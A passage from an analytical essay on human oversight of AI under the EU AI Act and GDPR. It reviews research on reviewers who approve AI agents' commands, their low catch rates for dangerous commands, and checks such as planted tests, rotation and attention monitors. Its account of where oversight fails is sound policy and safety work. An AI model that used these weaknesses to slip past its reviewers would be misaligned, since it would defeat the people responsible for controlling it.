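Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a hiring system that went on sale in November 2027 without ever meeting Article 14.

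One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Companies will need this guidance because the Act is vague about what would prove that oversight works. Providers must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including with Article 14, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a trial to test whether reviewers catch errors.

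The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems once they are on the market, and the Commission must issue guidance on this by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The Commission could use either document to call for results from real reviewers. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, already has its own guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*. In the meantime, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says that whether a human fallback is real is "settled, if at all, by contract".

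The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies, and its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the natural reading is that a person must take part in the decision. An overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't have to take part in every decision but must be able to step in. The paper argues that this kind of supervision, done well, may protect people better.

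Workload limits how carefully a person can review an AI system's decisions. If a bank's system decided 1,000 loan applications a day, a reviewer who had to approve every decision would have less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Examining only 32 doubtful cases, with the power to suspend the system, would allow 15 minutes for each, but those cases would have to reach the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that appointing competent reviewers is not enough because oversight also depends on which outputs they receive. The paper did not test how well reviewers perform.

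European data-protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a reflexive click shouldn't satisfy that law either. Neither law sets out how to recognise a reflexive click.

### The dispute over whether people can do it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggested to Green that they cannot. People accept wrong recommendations and also override correct ones, so a high override rate does not prove good oversight. Green also objected that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the official who signs off each result, and escape blame for the harm.

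Green proposes shifting the main check on algorithms from individuals to institutions. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed and cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors. They argue that oversight is effective if the person has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and intentions that suit the role. A reviewer with only seconds to decide may be unable to learn enough or to act.

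A programmer answering permission prompts meets some of these conditions. They can refuse a command, but they may not know what a script contains. After dozens of harmless prompts, their attention may also lapse, which Sterz and colleagues would count as a loss of self-control. The programmer also wants the work finished, which can conflict with their responsibility to stop it.

This account can't refute Green by itself. Someone who can prevent a harm, knows how, is paying attention and wants to prevent it will usually do so, almost by definition. Green doubts that real reviewers often meet these conditions.

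Later work has moved towards judging oversight by its results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They concede that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, and that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. They recommend extra layers, such as developers who look for patterns of error over weeks and compliance staff who can demand changes. Langer and Baum co-wrote both this paper and the one by Sterz and colleagues, so this is partly the same group refining its view.

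*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and research on job design, suggests that overseers are more likely to have suitable intentions when their work is satisfying and motivating. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had one. This result doesn't show whether having a choice helps people prevent crashes. Still, a reviewer whose refusals never change anything might feel the same way.

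The evidence on both sides is weaker than the volume of writing suggests. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most experiments use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and much of the remaining literature is conceptual.

The studies of people who approve AI agents' actions support part of each argument. The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is about what Green would have predicted. But better-organised information helped reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and feedback helped them in the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, so people's ability to review isn't fixed. Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore seems better supported than the conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms.

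### Checklists and trials

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of producing evidence of compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the reviewers about automation bias. Or researchers could watch reviewers for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they notice and correct.

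A checklist takes few resources, but an organisation could meet every item on it even if its reviewers caught no errors. Trials measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they need expert staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or when new reviewers start. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, perhaps by running a trial when the checklist result is unclear. However, a checklist can produce a clear result without showing whether reviewers catch errors, so this plan could miss ineffective oversight. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

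An employer who wants to check reviewers between trials has several options, and each of them records a proxy.

| Check | Proxy | How a reviewer could drift into passing without reviewing | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Seconds before a decision | The case stays open while their mind is elsewhere | AI review, as a correlation |
| Required explanation | A written reason | Stock phrases become a habit | AI-assisted decisions, for a related method |
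| Planted tests | Share of known items caught | They learn what the tests look like | AI review for one-off tests; airports and laboratories for repeated ones |
| Random timing | A response at an unpredictable moment | They respond to the cue and ignore the content | Trains |
| Rotation | Hours on the task | They bring the same habits to each new shift | Radar watch-keeping |
| Second reviewer | Two approvals | Each relies on the other to look | Breast screening and cockpits |
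| Fewer, larger decisions | Approval of a plan or a selected case | A long plan gets one quick click | AI review, with mixed results |
| AI system that watches the reviewer | Gaze, typing or scrolling | Their eyes move over the page without taking it in | Cars and locomotives |

### Time and written reasons

Someone who approves a long command half a second after it appears has not read it, but a 30-second delay is little evidence that they have. People who found hidden faults in AI-written code took longer than those who missed them. This may be because careful people take longer, in which case making careless people wait would not help. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who read a full log took longer than those with an organised summary and did no better. Forcing people to slow down also did not help in laboratory searches for rare targets. A minimum time might still be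 worth having to stop the fastest clicks.

Having to explain a decision can make people more attentive, but the effect depends on which decisions they must explain. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid writing one. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both overrides and approvals would remove that incentive. Green treats written justifications as something researchers still need to evaluate, and AI systems that can draft a plausible reason in seconds have since made them weaker evidence of thought.

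A related method makes reviewers form their own view before they see the AI system's answer. A judge who sees a high risk score first, for instance, may pay more attention to facts that fit it. According to Sterz and colleagues, research on AI-assisted decisions suggests that making people spend time thinking about a case first partly counters this effect, although they like the system less. The method suits a loan application better than a permission prompt, where the reviewer has nothing to decide until the agent proposes something. A prompt could instead ask what the command would delete. This resembles the locomotive alerter that required a thinking response, and a reviewer might learn to answer a familiar question without much thought.

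### Planted tests at random times

Planted tests measure what a reviewer catches, which is closer to the purpose of oversight than time or paperwork. Anthropic's experiment showed that employers can use these tests on people who approve agents' actions. But each tester saw only one planted test, so the experiment can't show what happens when tests continue for months. Evidence about repeated tests comes mainly from airports and laboratories, where people sometimes recognised the tests or got better only at finding the planted item. Training may be similarly narrow. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors got better at spotting those errors.

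An employer should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, since refusing everything would pass every test.

Random timing helps stop reviewers from learning when to pay attention, though it doesn't disguise the test itself. East Germany's Sifa 86 used random timing to prevent train drivers from pressing at their own rhythm. If a reviewer got exactly one test a day, even at a random hour, they could relax after catching it until the next morning. Giving every prompt an independent chance of being a test avoids this. With a chance of 1 in 200 and 200 prompts a day, a reviewer would get one test a day on average, but none on 37% of days and two or more on 26%.

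### How many tests it takes

Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands at first and later only 5%, roughly the rates early and late in a session in Anthropic's experiment. To detect such a fall, a supervisor needs about this many tests in each of two periods:

- *n* = [1.645 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a steady reviewer has got worse (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from *p* to *q*. With rates of 0.17 and 0.05, *n* is about 83. The supervisor would expect about 14 catches in the first period and four in the second.

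At one test a day, each period would last nearly three months, so the supervisor would need about five and a half months to detect that the reviewer had stopped catching most of what they once caught. Detecting a smaller change would take longer. A fall by half, from 17% to 8.5%, would require about 190 tests in each period.

Pooling results across reviewers is faster. Twenty reviewers with one test a day each would produce 83 tests in just over four days, but the results would show only whether the team had got worse on average, not which reviewers had. Giving one reviewer more tests a day would also take less time, but it would make dangerous commands seem more common, which might temporarily make the reviewer more careful. The reviewer would also have more chances to learn what a test looks like. Recognised tests inflate the measured catch rate, as the calculation for airport screeners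 showed, so a real decline could still go undetected after 83 tests.

A regulator needs far fewer tests to detect oversight that is barely working. Suppose it expected reviewers to catch 90% of planted errors and failed anyone who missed at least three out of five. A reviewer who met the standard would fail less than 1% of the time, while one who caught 17% would fail about 96% of the time. Five tests are too few to judge anyone in between, since a reviewer who caught 60% would pass about two times in three. But they would be easy to add to a checklist.

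### Rotation and second reviewers

Mackworth's experiments showed that people detect less over a long watch, which is a reason to limit shifts. Langer and colleagues mention that a checklist could include a maximum duration for oversight tasks. Rotation should help if reviewers are tired, but less if they have learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, because they will still believe that after a break. Even if a break fully restored the reviewer in the example, they would catch only 17% of dangerous commands.

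Changing reviewers also has a drawback, because a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did earlier. In cases like the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

Two reviewers who each independently caught 17% would together catch 31%, and it would take 13 to catch 90%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because what one person overlooks is often hard for others to see. Testers and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

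Reviewers may also look less carefully when they know that someone else will check. Gaube and colleagues identified a risk of diffuse responsibility in a hiring system with two official overseers, though they did so by applying their framework to the arrangement, not by measuring anyone's behaviour. The AI Act's requirement for separate confirmation of a remote identification is therefore sensible, especially if neither person sees the other's answer first.

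### Fewer and larger decisions

Trials with AI agents have had mixed results from giving people fewer things to approve, which should leave more time for each. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than individual commands, but fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study.

Which decisions are sent to a person may matter more than how many. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability, such as 95%. The system acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses from the set if it has several. For certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose from all the options.

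The method misses errors when the system gives only one answer and that answer is wrong, because nobody reviews those cases. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers. That works for sorting X-rays into diagnoses, but an AI agent can run an almost unlimited variety of commands.

### An AI system that watches the reviewer

Software could track a reviewer's eyes, scrolling or typing and warn them when they seem inattentive. The best evidence on such monitors comes from vehicles, where cameras can detect a driver who looks away but not one who looks at a hazard and expects the car to deal with it. A reviewer who trusts an AI agent may likewise read its command and expect the agent to have dealt with any problem. Typing would be a particularly bad measure of attention, because the more successful reviewers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues typed very little.

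A fair trial would monitor the attention of a randomly chosen half of a team of reviewers, plant the same tests for everyone, and after several months compare how many each half caught. If the monitored reviewers looked at the screen for longer but caught no more, the monitor would have changed only the behaviour it measured.

Employers in the EU would also have to consider what the software infers. According to Langer and colleagues, the AI Act prohibits inferring emotions in high-risk settings but allows inferring physical states such as fatigue. They ask whether fatigue that is a symptom of depression would still count as physical. Boredom, which is probably more common among people who approve prompts all day, would be at least as hard to classify.
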